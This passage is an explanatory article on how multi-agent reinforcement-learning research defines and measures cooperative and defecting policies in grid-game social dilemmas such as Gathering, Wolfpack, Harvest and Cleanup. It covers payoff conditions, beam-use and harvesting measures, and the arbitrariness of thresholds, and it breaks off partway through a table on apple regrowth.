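# Defining cooperative and defecting policies in Markov-game social dilemmas

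## What is a social dilemma when the game unfolds over many steps?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party can gain by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. Villagers who share a fishery face one, as do farmers who must jointly repair their irrigation channels each year. Game theorists have mostly studied such situations as matrix games, in which each player makes one choice, to cooperate or to defect, and a table gives the payoffs. More recently, researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a field in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, have studied the same conflict in simple video games that run for hundreds of steps. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) named these games sequential social dilemmas. It defines one as a game played over time (a Markov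 game) together with a set of policies that count as cooperative and a set that count as defecting. The paper uses the payoffs and tests of the matrix game almost unchanged.

### The two-move game

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and the rules treat them alike, so four numbers describe the whole game. Each player gets R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The table below shows the Prisoner's Dilemma with the numbers that Leibo and colleagues use. Each cell gives the row player's payoff.

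| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 4 | P = 1 |

A matrix game is a social dilemma if its payoffs satisfy four conditions:

1. R > P. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S. A player prefers mutual cooperation to being the only cooperator.
3. 2R > T + S. Steady cooperation beats an even chance of being the exploiter or the victim. Without this condition a pair could do just as well by taking turns to exploit each other.
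4. T > R, or P > S, or both.

When T > R, a player whose partner cooperates can gain by defecting, which game theorists call greed. When P > S, a player whose partner defects loses by cooperating, which they call fear. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, defines greed as the difference T − R and fear as the difference P − S, and explicitly excludes the everyday meanings. In the table above, both differences equal 1, so a player has a reason to defect whatever the partner does.

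Two other games pass the test with only one of the two motives. In Chicken (R = 3, P = 0, S = 1, T = 4), the motive is greed; there is no fear because mutual defection is the worst outcome. In Stag Hunt (R = 4, P = 1, S = 0, T = 3), the motive is fear, not greed, because a player who expects the partner to cooperate does best by cooperating too.

Dawes used a stricter definition in *Social Dilemmas* (1980), a review written for psychologists. He required that defecting give each individual a higher payoff no matter what the others do, and that everyone be better off if all cooperate than if all defect. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets both conditions, but Chicken and Stag Hunt fail the first. Most work on longer games uses the looser test, so a game can count as a social dilemma even if cooperating is sometimes in a player's own interest.

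### From one move to a thousand steps

In a Markov game, players make a long series of choices instead of one. The game has a set of states and a set of actions for each player. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, including where each player stands, which way each one faces, and which apples are on the ground. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state based on the current state and everyone's actions, and each player has a reward function that determines what they earn on that step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and actions, not on anything earlier. A matrix game is the special case with one state.

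Shapley introduced such games in 1953 as "stochastic games". In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman proposed them as a setting for learning programs. He worked only with two players with exactly opposed goals, and acknowledged that this left no room to study cooperation. Social dilemmas need the general form, in which each player has a separate reward function and their interests partly agree and partly clash.

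Players in these games rarely see the whole state. Each gets a partial observation, usually a window of squares around or in front of it. The window is 16 by 21 squares in the games that Leibo and colleagues built, and smaller in several later ones. If a rival strips a patch of apples just outside the window, the player can't see that the apples are gone until it walks back.

A policy is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probability of each action, given what the player observes. Leibo and colleagues use policies that depend only on the current observation. Littman's general definition lets the choice depend on the whole history of interaction, and a player needs something like that to reciprocate an act by its partner that it can no longer observe.

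The quality of a policy is its return, the total reward it collects, often with later rewards counting for less. Write rₜ for the reward a player receives at step t, and γ (gamma) for a discount factor between 0 and 1. The long-term value of starting in state s₀ is then

V(s₀) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance decides. Leibo and colleagues set γ to 0.99 by default, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Littman offers a more concrete reading of γ, as the probability that the game continues after the current move; at 0.99 a player could expect about 100 moves. Researchers often train with the discounted sum and then report the plain total over an episode, so it's worth checking which of the two a given number is.

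V depends on the policies of all the players, since they jointly determine both the rewards and the next state. A policy therefore has a value only relative to the other players' policies, just as "defect" in the table above is worth 4 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector.

### The four games

Most work on labelling policies uses one of four games, all played on a grid seen from above. Leibo and colleagues introduced Gathering and Wolfpack, each for two learning players. Harvest and Cleanup are for larger groups, and the rules below come mainly from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), which used groups of five.

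In **Gathering**, players collect apples worth 1 point each. A collected apple disappears and comes back after a fixed number of steps. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove a player from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only benefit of attacking is time to collect apples without competition from that player. Experimenters can adjust how long apples take to return, which makes them scarce or plentiful, and how long a removed player stays out, which changes how much a successful attack harms the victim.

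In **Wolfpack**, two players, the wolves, chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance (the capture radius) receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. The rule reflects the idea that a lone wolf can kill the prey but may lose the carcass to scavengers, whereas two wolves can guard it. The experimenters can adjust the radius and the size of the bonus for hunting together.

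Apples are worth 1 point in **Harvest** too, but they grow back only near other apples. An empty spot has a 5% chance of growing a new apple if there are three or more apples within two squares of it, 2% if there are two, 0.5% if there is one, and zero if there are none. If these chances apply at every step, the average wait for a new apple is 20 steps in a full patch and 200 steps beside a single remaining apple. If the players pick a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends. Each player gains by eating quickly, but the group does better if its members leave enough apples for the patch to regrow.

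In **Cleanup**, players collect apples from a field, but how fast the apples grow depends on a river some distance away, where waste keeps building up. More waste slows growth, and beyond a certain level no apples grow at all. Each episode starts just past that level, so somebody has to clean the river before anybody can eat. Players clean with a beam, and firing it neither adds nor subtracts points. However, cleaning takes time away from collecting apples, which go to whoever is in the field. Staying there while others clean is free-riding, which means benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to provide it.

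Hughes and colleagues class Cleanup as a public goods dilemma, in which someone must make a sacrifice to provide a shared resource, and Harvest as a commons dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to use up a shared resource. So cooperation means doing extra work in Cleanup and holding back in Harvest. In both games, players can also punish each other with a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

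These rules vary between papers. In the *Gossip Agents* (2026) version of Harvest, the beam removes its target from play for some steps, and there is no fine. In the *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) version of Cleanup, a player loses 1 point each time it fires the cleaning beam, so cleaning lowers its reward directly as well as taking time. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster suite of such games, calls the pair Commons Harvest and Clean Up and offers Harvest on three maps, two of which have rooms that players can guard. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) hides some of the rules, so players must find out by trial which tools clear which kind of waste. Two results reported for Cleanup may therefore come from games in which the same act affects reward differently.

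### Reading the payoffs of a long game

An empirical payoff matrix summarizes a long game in a table like the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma. An experimenter takes some policies labelled cooperative and some labelled defecting, has them play each other in every pairing, and averages the returns. R is the average for two cooperative policies, P is the average for two defecting policies, and the mixed pairing gives S and T. The reader then treats the choice of a policy as a single move and applies the four conditions. Only comparisons between cells matter, so an R of 300 apples is uninformative without P, S and T. Leibo and colleagues also plot each matrix as a point, with fear (P − S) on the horizontal axis and greed (T − R) on the vertical. Among the matrices that pass the other conditions, those like the Prisoner's Dilemma land at the top right, those like Chicken at the top left, and those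 like Stag Hunt at the bottom right.

With more players, the payoff table becomes unwieldy. Five players with two options each make 32 combinations. The usual replacement is the Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. His *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) studied either-or choices in which each person's decision affects the others, such as whether a hockey player wears a helmet when rivals may not. The horizontal axis gives x, the number of *other* players who cooperate. One curve, C(x), shows what one more player earns by cooperating, and the other, D(x), shows what the same player earns by defecting. For five players, the diagram needs ten points, five on each curve.

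Reading the diagram means comparing the two curves at the same x. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one partner, C rises from 0 to 3 and D rises from 1 to 4. D is higher at both ends. The gap at the left end, where the partner defects, is fear, and the gap at the right end, where the partner cooperates, is greed. In Chicken and Stag Hunt the curves cross. The number of cooperators tends to fall where D is higher, because a selfish player will switch to defecting, and tends to rise where C is higher. A group of N players faces a social dilemma if the right end of C lies above the left ends of both curves and there is fear, greed or both. This version has no counterpart to the condition 2R > T + S, which makes mutual cooperation better than taking turns defecting.

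Hughes and colleagues write a cooperator's payoff as a function of the total number of cooperators, but one of their conditions uses this payoff when that number is zero, so there is no cooperator to receive it. Counting cooperators only among the other players, as Guo, Fang and colleagues do when they explain their own diagrams, avoids this problem.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) also suggests looking for the smallest number of players who must cooperate before each of them does better than under universal defection. A larger number generally means that the group needs more coordination to escape universal defection. The review notes that the diagram assumes a player's payoff depends only on the player's own choice and on how many others cooperate. This is a simplification in a long game. Each point is an average over many episodes (30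 in *SocialJax*, 225 in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025)) and over whichever policies the experimenter drew from each set.

### No button marked "cooperate"

The matrix and the diagram both require policies already labeled as cooperative or defecting, but many games don't define those labels. In Gathering and Wolfpack, a player has eight actions: step in one of four directions, turn left or right, fire the beam, or stand still. Cleanup's cleaning beam comes closest to a cooperative action, but a player might fire it twice in an episode or two hundred times. Harvest has no such action, since cooperating there often means leaving an apple alone. Some grid games do include explicit labels. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, which Guo, Shi and colleagues include, players pick up tokens that stand for "cooperate" or "defect" and then meet to compare what they hold.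 In Gathering, Wolfpack, Harvest and Cleanup, someone has to look at a thousand steps of walking, turning and firing and decide which label applies.

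## Why does cooperation belong to a whole policy, and why does it come in degrees?

Leibo and colleagues apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to policies rather than elementary actions, because the same action can serve different purposes. In Gathering, a player who steps forward may be walking to an apple, lining up a shot at the other player or dodging one, and an observer can tell which only by watching what comes before and after the step. They add that the words usually apply by degree, since one policy may attack constantly and another only occasionally.

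### Why not label the moves?

Firing the beam can enforce a rule or harm an innocent player, depending on the game and the target. In Gathering, its only use is to knock out a rival. But when Hughes and colleagues gave players in Harvest a built-in dislike of falling behind the others, those players used the beam to fine over-harvesters, and the group collected more as a result. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes a berry-picking game in which some berries are taboo, and a player who eats one is marked by a change of colour that the others can see. A player who hits a marked player gains a net 15 points, while one who hits an unmarked player loses 20. The target loses 35 in both cases.

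Even when every move can be labeled as cooperation or defection, the labels don't carry over to the policy. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the policy called tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Against a partner who always defects, it defects in every round but the first, so a log of its moves looks almost identical to that of a policy that always defects. The two policies differ in how they would have treated a cooperative partner, which the log doesn't show. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, similarly argues that in longer games the dilemma is a property of the game over policies, not of any single state.

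### Choices that take time and skill

In a matrix game, both players commit before either learns the other's move. Leibo and colleagues point out that in real dilemmas people decide only "quasi-simultaneously", because each can react to what the other has started to do. A wolf that reaches the prey first may see its partner approaching and wait, or see nobody and attack alone. A wolf that set out to hunt with its partner can end up capturing the prey alone, and it may be impossible to identify the step at which it decided to. The wolf also can't distinguish a partner just outside its observation window from no partner.

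Cooperating or defecting in a Markov game can also take skill. A player who wants to cooperate in a matrix game simply picks that option. In the longer games, either choice may take difficult sequences of actions that a player must first learn to execute (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*). *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2016) separates making the choice from carrying it out. Its model first infers what the other players intend and decides whether to cooperate or compete, then runs a planning program to carry out the decision. The learners in Gathering and Wolfpack have no such division, and often have to learn which choice to make while they are still learning how to carry out either one.

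Behaviour early in training may not reflect any choice. Players in these experiments start by picking every action at random from the eight available, so they fire the beam on about one step in eight before they have learned what it does. By the end of training only 10% of actions are random, but a player that would otherwise never fire still shoots about once every 80 steps.

Cooperating and defecting can also differ in difficulty. In Gathering, attacking is harder than collecting apples because a player has to aim at a moving rival, whereas it can collect apples while mostly ignoring the other player. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. A wolf that hunts alone may therefore never have learned to hunt with others, and an observer can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it would have preferred to. Effective cooperation may also be difficult to learn with a partner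 that consistently defects.

### The definition: two sets and a gap

Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a triple (M, Πᶜ, Πᴰ), where M is the Markov game and Πᶜ and Πᴰ are disjoint sets of cooperative and defecting policies. Given a policy from each set, πᶜ and πᴰ, and a starting state s, the payoffs R(s), P(s), S(s) and T(s) are the first player's long-term values from s. They fill the same cells as in the empirical payoff matrix.

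The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are states s from which these payoffs meet the four conditions for a social dilemma in a matrix game. The starting state matters because if Harvest began with every patch bare, nobody could collect anything under any policy, and there would be no dilemma.

To fill the two sets, an experimenter picks a behavioural measure α that gives each policy a number. For Gathering the natural choice is aggressiveness, which Leibo and colleagues gauge by how often a policy fires the beam. The experimenter then picks two thresholds, α_c and α_d:

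π is in Πᶜ exactly when α(π) < α_c

π is in Πᴰ exactly when α(π) > α_d

The sets of cooperative and defecting policies do not overlap as long as α_c is no higher than α_d. For a measure such as cleaning effort, where a higher number means more cooperation, the inequalities are reversed. The definition is not circular, because policies are labelled by their behaviour and payoffs are used to test whether there is a dilemma. An experimenter can sort policies into gentle and aggressive ones, compute the four payoffs, and find no dilemma.

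Leibo and colleagues note that the two sets may not cover every legal policy. If α_c is lower than α_d, a policy that scores between them has no label and never enters the payoff matrix. They describe this gap as unavoidable because, in practice, cooperativeness "is usually a graded property".

The later definition by Hughes and colleagues has no such gap, because it defines the set of policies Π as the union of the two labelled sets, so every policy in Π is cooperative or defecting. The two versions agree if Π means only the policies that an experimenter has set aside for comparison. That reading matters because Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal if the policy in Π that earns the most over the next few steps is a defecting one. If Π also included the policies between the two sets, the best short-term policy might have no label.

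Comparing only full cooperation with full defection can miss the best policy. Garrido-Merchán works through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a discount factor of 0.6, and a partner who plays tit-for-tat. Always cooperating has a discounted return of 7.5 and always defecting has 6.5, so cooperation looks like the best reply if those are the only two policies compared. But a policy that alternates between the two actions, starting with a defection, cooperates half the time and has a return of about 7.8.

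Partial cooperation can also be a player's best choice. In a public goods example from *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, players contribute to a shared fund that multiplies contributions by a larger factor up to some level and by a smaller factor beyond it. The players have also agreed to share part of their rewards with one another. Suppose there are four players and the factors are 3 and 2 (invented numbers). A player who keeps between 50% and 75% of its own reward does best by contributing up to that level and no more.

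### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, both players are present for 800 steps of a Gathering episode, and the experimenter sets α_c at 0.02 and α_d at 0.10. Three policies play under these conditions.

| Beam shots | Steps with both players present | Rate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 800 | 0.01 | Cooperative |
| 40 | 800 | 0.05 | None |
| 120 | 800 | 0.15 | Defecting |

Under these thresholds, a cooperative policy fires fewer than 16 shots over 800 steps, and a defecting one fires more than 80. The policy with 40 shots becomes a defector if the experimenter lowers α_d to 0.04, or a cooperator if the experimenter instead raises α_c to 0.06. The untrained player that fires at random has a rate of 0.125, so it counts as a defector under the original thresholds.

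### What does a rate leave out?

Players with very different policies can have the same firing rate. At a rate of 0.05, a player fires 40 shots in 800 steps. It could fire them in one long burst just as the apples return, or one every 20 steps. It could aim all of them at its rival or fire most of them at empty ground. It could fire only after being hit, or shoot on sight. Most people would hesitate to call the player that only shoots back and the one that shoots on sight equally cooperative.

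With more than two players, an overall score also hides who benefits. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) gives each player a separate degree of cooperation toward every co-player, from 0 for full defection to 1 for full cooperation. A player with degrees of 1 and 0 toward two co-players has the same average as a player with 0.5 toward both. This difference is crucial in the circular games the paper studies, where A can help B, B can help C, and C can help A, but nobody can directly repay the player who helped them. If B takes A's help and gives C nothing, the separate degrees are needed to identify B as the free-rider.

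The measured value of α(π) depends on the game and the partner as well as the policy, although the notation shows only the policy. The player that only shoots back might fire 40 times against an aggressive partner and never against a peaceful one. A measured rate is therefore an estimate of what a policy does under the conditions the experimenter sampled. Garrido-Merchán similarly treats returns as belonging to a pair of policies.

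The estimate is also noisy. Suppose a policy's true rate under fixed conditions is 0.015, which would make it cooperative in the example above. It would fire about 12 times in an average 800-step episode. But if each step is an independent draw, it would fire 16 times or more in about 15% of episodes, and anyone who saw only one of those would not call it cooperative. If shots come in bursts, the estimate is probably noisier still. Running more episodes reduces this error, but it doesn't show how the policy behaves under conditions the experimenter never tried.

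### Aren't the thresholds arbitrary?

The rules of Gathering give no reason to choose a threshold of 0.02 over 0.03, so its exact position is arbitrary. Medical statisticians have complained for decades about splitting continuous measures at a threshold. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that a label such as "hypertensive" helps in the clinic but argue that such simplicity has drawbacks in research. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, warns that results can vary with the cut-off and that splitting a measure into two groups loses the most information.

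The more serious worry is how the cut-off is chosen. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, objected to a method that derived it from the data under analysis. The equivalent here would be to try thresholds until the payoff matrix came out as a Prisoner's Dilemma. An experimenter can avoid this by fixing both thresholds before computing any payoffs. Altman also noted that many statisticians prefer three or more groups, because two can't reveal a nonlinear trend. Two thresholds create three groups, but the payoff matrix uses only the outer two. Running the middle policies as well would show whether returns change steadily with aggression or jump at some point.

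An arbitrary cut-off does little harm if moving it doesn't change the conclusion. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), which reports public goods experiments in 134 Honduran villages, counts people as high contributors if they end above a cut-off, and repeats the analysis with cut-offs of 5, 6 and 7 lempiras. Some estimated effects changed, such as that of having more friends, but the broad findings about who ends up contributing a lot did not. The same check would be easy to run on beam use.

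The gap between the thresholds, 0.02 and 0.10, also prevents a small miscount from giving a policy the opposite label, though it can still remove the label. With a single cut-off, one extra shot can reclassify a cooperator as a defector.

In practice, experimenters often don't set numerical thresholds. Leibo and colleagues assigned policies to the cooperative and defecting sets according to the conditions in which the policies had trained. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, repeat the definition with α and both thresholds, but they too sort policies by training and set no numerical cut-off. This avoids an arbitrary number but leaves the boundary unstated.

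The best reply to the objection is that describing a policy doesn't require a threshold. An experimenter can report rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.15, and readers who want labels can draw their own lines. Measuring degrees of cooperation is also useful in one-shot games. *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014) let people choose how much to cooperate in a single decision, which made it possible to test the theory that people care mainly about efficiency. If they do, each person should give nothing when the benefit of cooperating is too small relative to its cost, and everything once the benefit is large enough. Giving half doesn't fit this theory, and an experiment that offered only a yes-or-no choice could not detect it.

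A two-by-two payoff matrix allows only one kind of cooperator and one kind of defector, so building one from degrees of cooperation requires a threshold. Le Gléau and colleagues define the dilemma itself without a threshold, by treating each player's payoff as a function of everyone's degrees of cooperation. In the two-player version, a player's payoff rises with its partner's cooperation and falls with its own, and at some levels a little extra cooperation gives the partner more than the giver loses. This definition is stricter than the four conditions. It excludes Stag Hunt, which lacks greed, so it is closer to Dawes's definition.

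Le Gléau and colleagues train only all-or-nothing policies, which either cooperate with a given co-player or don't, and mix them to produce the degrees between 0 and 1. For a degree of 0.3, the player chooses between the two versions at random at regular intervals, with a 30% probability of using the cooperative one.

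## What do beam use and pack hunting measure?

Leibo and colleagues introduced the first two behavioural measures in their 2017 experiments. They graded policies in Gathering by how often a player fires its beam, and in Wolfpack by how many wolves are present when the prey is caught. Both numbers are easy to compute from a log of play. How well they measure cooperation depends on why a player fires or hunts alone, and on what the beam does in the game being studied.

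### The beam-use rate

Since the only reason to tag a rival in Gathering is to get more apples, Leibo and colleagues treated frequent attempts to tag as defection. Their measure is

beam-use rate = beam actions ÷ steps with both players in the game

The denominator excludes the time after a successful attack when the attacker has nobody left to shoot at. Otherwise, an attacker would look more peaceful the longer its rival was out of the game. Suppose a player fires 60 shots in 1,000 steps and its rival is out for 400 of those steps. Dividing by all 1,000 steps gives a rate of 0.06, while dividing by the 600 steps they share gives 0.10.

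Each player learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the player's view and estimates the return that would follow each of the eight actions. The player usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves the estimate for a chosen action toward

reward on this step + γ × highest estimate at the next step

Firing earns no immediate reward, so its estimated value can rise only through the apples a player collects after its rival is removed. Removal takes two hits, so the first shot is useful only if a second follows. The two networks learned independently, each treating the other player as part of the environment. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and training ran for 40 million steps, or about 40,000 episodes.

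Agents used the beam more when apples were scarcer and when tagged players stayed out longer. These differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further learning changed how often agents used the beam, they almost always used it more. Agents took fewer random actions as training went on, so exploration is unlikely to explain the beam use.

The denominator can also distort comparisons. The definition doesn't exclude shots fired while the rival is removed, and the remaining random actions make a player fire about once every 80 steps. If both players are present for only 200 of 1,000 steps, the attacker fires about 10 stray shots while alone, which add 0.05 to its rate. This would exaggerate the effect of long removal times. But it is unlikely to create that effect by itself, because a player is removed only after being hit twice.

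### Wolves per capture

For Wolfpack, the measure is two minus the average number of wolves within the capture radius when one of them touches the prey. A lone capture counts as one wolf and a joint capture as two, so the measure equals the share of captures that a wolf made alone. If 7 of 10 captures are joint, the average is 1.7 and the measure is 0.3. Subtracting from two makes a higher number mean more defection, as it does for beam use.

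Leibo and colleagues found that wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the capture radius was wider. The result for the bonus is easier to interpret. The radius determines both which wolves are rewarded and which count as present, so widening it turns some lone captures into joint ones and can make the wolves look more cooperative even if neither changes its path. An experimenter could separate changes in behavior from changes in counting by counting wolves within a fixed distance of the prey, whatever radius the game uses for rewards.

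A lone capture may mean only that the wolf couldn't find its partner. Captures are also counted per pair, so a wolf's score may include lone captures that its partner made. If one wolf always waits for company and the other never does, both get the same score, which describes neither wolf's behavior. Recording which wolf touched the prey, and whether it could see its partner at the time, would help tell these cases apart. Pairing each wolf with a partner that reliably follows it would also help, because a wolf that still caught its prey alone would be doing so by choice or because it had never learned to wait.

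Joint captures are ambiguous too. A wolf that happens to stand inside the radius gets the full team reward even if it took no part in the chase. The measure also gives the same score to two different styles of joint hunting that Leibo and colleagues observed. Because the score is an average per capture, a pair that makes one joint capture in an episode scores the same as a pair that makes twenty.

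### Misses, opportunities and self-defence

Beam use can at least be attributed to one player, but it counts every shot, whether or not it hits. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) reported attempts and hits separately for a small two-player version of Cleanup, in which a zap works only on a player within two cells. They trained a cooperative agent and another that temporarily switches to an adversarial policy when its partner's actions bring it less than expected. Each agent also played against PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The table gives average totals over training.

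| Agent and partner | Zaps attempted | Zaps that hit | Share that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agent with a copy of itself | 11,000 | 3,300 | 30% |
| Cooperative agent with PPO | 31,000 | 6,000 | 19% |
| Switching agent with PPO | 60,000 | 12,000 | 20% |

Most zaps missed in all three settings. Between the first row and the last, attempts grew more than fivefold and hits less than fourfold, so how much more aggressive the switching agent appears depends on whether we count attempts or hits.

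Counting attempts is better than counting hits for grading a policy's intentions, because hits also depend on aim and on how well the target dodges. A player that repeatedly shoots at its rival and misses is hardly cooperative. But the beam-use rate also includes shots at empty ground, which aren't attempts to tag anyone. A compromise is to count only shots fired with another player in range.

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) defines the matching denominator, a sanctioning opportunity, as a moment when one player is close enough to zap another. The paper records whether the player fires or holds back at each opportunity. Suppose two players each fire 20 shots at others in 1,000 steps, but the first has 25 opportunities and the second has 400 (invented numbers). Both fire 0.02 shots per step, but the first fires at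 80% of its opportunities and the second at 5%. The first player may have had fewer opportunities because it spent most of the episode far from everyone else.

Neither denominator distinguishes self-defence from other beam use. In Gathering, a player that never fires back can lose much of the episode to repeated removals, whereas one that fires back gets some time alone with the apples. Who fired first isn't conclusive either, because a player may fire first in response to its rival turning to face it, and that turn doesn't count as beam use.

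### When selfish attacks help the group

In the same year as the Gathering experiments, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a forerunner of Harvest with the same kind of regrowth. Much as in Gathering, the beam removed its target for 25 steps, and firing it had no penalty except the time it took.

The learners went through three phases. At first they moved almost at random and soon stopped tagging because they found no benefit in it, while apples remained plentiful. After about 900 episodes, they had become so good at harvesting that they depleted the apples. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they acted randomly. From about episode 1,500, they learned to tag one another, first when apples were very scarce and later when apples were more plentiful.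 The group's total return recovered and slightly exceeded its original level.

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to the removal of some players, which reduced the pressure on the apples and gave them time to grow back. When the experimenters disabled tagging, the players learned much less sustainable policies.

The players tagged each other to take apples for themselves, so it's reasonable to call the tagging aggressive. But if we had scored fewer beams as more cooperation, the group would have looked most cooperative just before it stripped the commons, and increasingly uncooperative while the apples recovered. In Gathering, by contrast, apples return after a fixed time however many the players take, so removing a player doesn't protect the supply.

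In another experiment, only one of twelve players could tag. That player took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably, earning more than they did. Returns were also less equal on maps where players could keep one another out. The group's higher total therefore doesn't mean that everyone shared in the gain.

### The beam as a fine

Hughes and colleagues replaced removal with a 50-point fine in their 2018 versions of Harvest and Cleanup. A player who fired and missed lost no points. Ordinary learners failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game, so the researchers gave some of them an aversion to earning less than others. They adapted this aversion from an economic model of why people in laboratory games reject or punish unequal outcomes.

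An agent with this aversion learns from its reward minus a penalty for being behind:

u = r − (w ÷ (N − 1)) × (sum of the amounts by which others are ahead)

Here r is the agent's own reward on that step, N is the number of players, and w is the strength of the aversion. Because players rarely eat apples on the same step, the agent judges who is ahead by comparing running totals of recent rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade. The strongest results came with w = 5. At that setting, an agent in a group of five that trails only one player, by 2 points, loses 5 ÷ 4 × 2 = 2.5 points on that step, more than it would gain from two apples.

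Fining the leader removes the penalty for being behind, because a loss of 50 points puts the leader's running total far behind. In Harvest, the player ahead at any moment is often the one that has been eating fastest, so fines tend to land on over-harvesters while they are over-harvesting. Effective policing did not develop when the penalty for being behind arrived late.

In Harvest, one agent with this aversion among five players was enough for the group to collect more apples, keep them growing for longer and get a higher total return than a group of ordinary learners. Hughes and colleagues still describe the method as "grossly inefficient". Each successful fine takes 51 points from the group, 50 from the player fined and 1 from the player who imposes it, and fines used up much of the extra harvest.

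Judged by the beam-use rate from Gathering, the agent that made the harvest sustainable in this game would count as a defector, and a player that stripped patches but never fired would count as a cooperator.

In a separate test, the experimenters put two players in different rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player could press a button that removed the richer player's uncollected apples, without gaining any itself. Agents averse to earning less pressed it, even though this only destroyed food. The same aversion led agents to discipline over-harvesters in Harvest, so their doing so doesn't show that they were trying to protect the apples. The aversion didn't help in Cleanup either, where a fine can hurt a free-rider but doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

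### Who gets hit, and why?

Counting hits separately by target recovers some of the information lost in a total. Köster and colleagues did this in their berry game, where players who break a taboo carry a visible mark. Hits on unmarked players dropped early in training. Hits on marked players first rose, as the learners became better at enforcement, and then fell as compliance improved and they ate fewer taboo berries. A total would have combined this later fall with the early decline in misdirected punishment.

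Total beam use can also stay the same while its purpose changes. Vinitsky and colleagues gave agents a module that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour, and a small internal reward for punishing in line with that prediction. They tested the agents in two games where players zap each other both to punish and to compete for food. Group returns rose in both games. The number of zaps did not visibly change in one and increased in the other, so the improvement must have come from how the agents used zaps.

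Researchers still report raw counts. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses total zaps and total cleaning actions to study cooperation in Cleanup. Both fell during training, zaps to between 50 and 100 per episode and cleaning actions to about 200. If fewer zaps indicate more cooperation and fewer cleaning actions indicate less, the two measures give opposite results. The fall in zaps might mean that players attacked one another less, or that they punished free-riders less.

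Other recent work includes beam use in its definitions of cooperation and defection. For a two-player version of Harvest, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) defines cooperation as never stunning the other player and sometimes waiting for apples to regrow, and defection as stunning the other player and harvesting everything. A player that waits for regrowth and stuns those who don't, roughly as a policing agent would, fits neither definition. The definitions also make it hard to tell how much of a defector's advantage comes from harvesting, because a cooperator paired with a defector earns slightly less than nothing, mostly from spending so much of the game stunned.

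In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the Cleanup beam fines its target 50 points and removes it for 25 steps. A player could fire it to punish a free-rider, to get a rival away from the apples, or for both reasons, and we couldn't tell which even from a record of every target.

Language-model agents provide another kind of evidence because experimenters can ask them to explain each action. Guo and colleagues did this in their version of Harvest, where a zap sends its target back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps. One agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 identified another player as the main one stripping the patches, and noted that zapping it once or twice "did not stop it". This reads more like failed enforcement than an attack for private gain. However, a stated reason may not be what drove the action, and stopping that player would also have left more apples for the agent.

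## What do harvesting rate and cleaning effort measure?

In Harvest and Cleanup, a player can defect without firing at anyone, by stripping a patch of apples or by staying away from the river. Researchers therefore also count the apples each player eats and the river tiles each player cleans. These counts are hard to interpret because eating one apple or cleaning one tile can affect the group a great deal or not at all, depending on how many apples or polluted tiles are left.

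### What one apple costs the group

The simplest measure for Harvest is the harvesting rate, the number of apples a player eats per step. Its main fault is that it counts all apples equally. Suppose a patch has five spots arranged as a plus sign, so that every spot is within two squares of all the others. With the regrowth chances from Hughes and colleagues, the expected number of new apples per step is the number of empty spots times each spot's chance of regrowth.

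| Apples hanging | Empty spots | Chance per empty spot | New apples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
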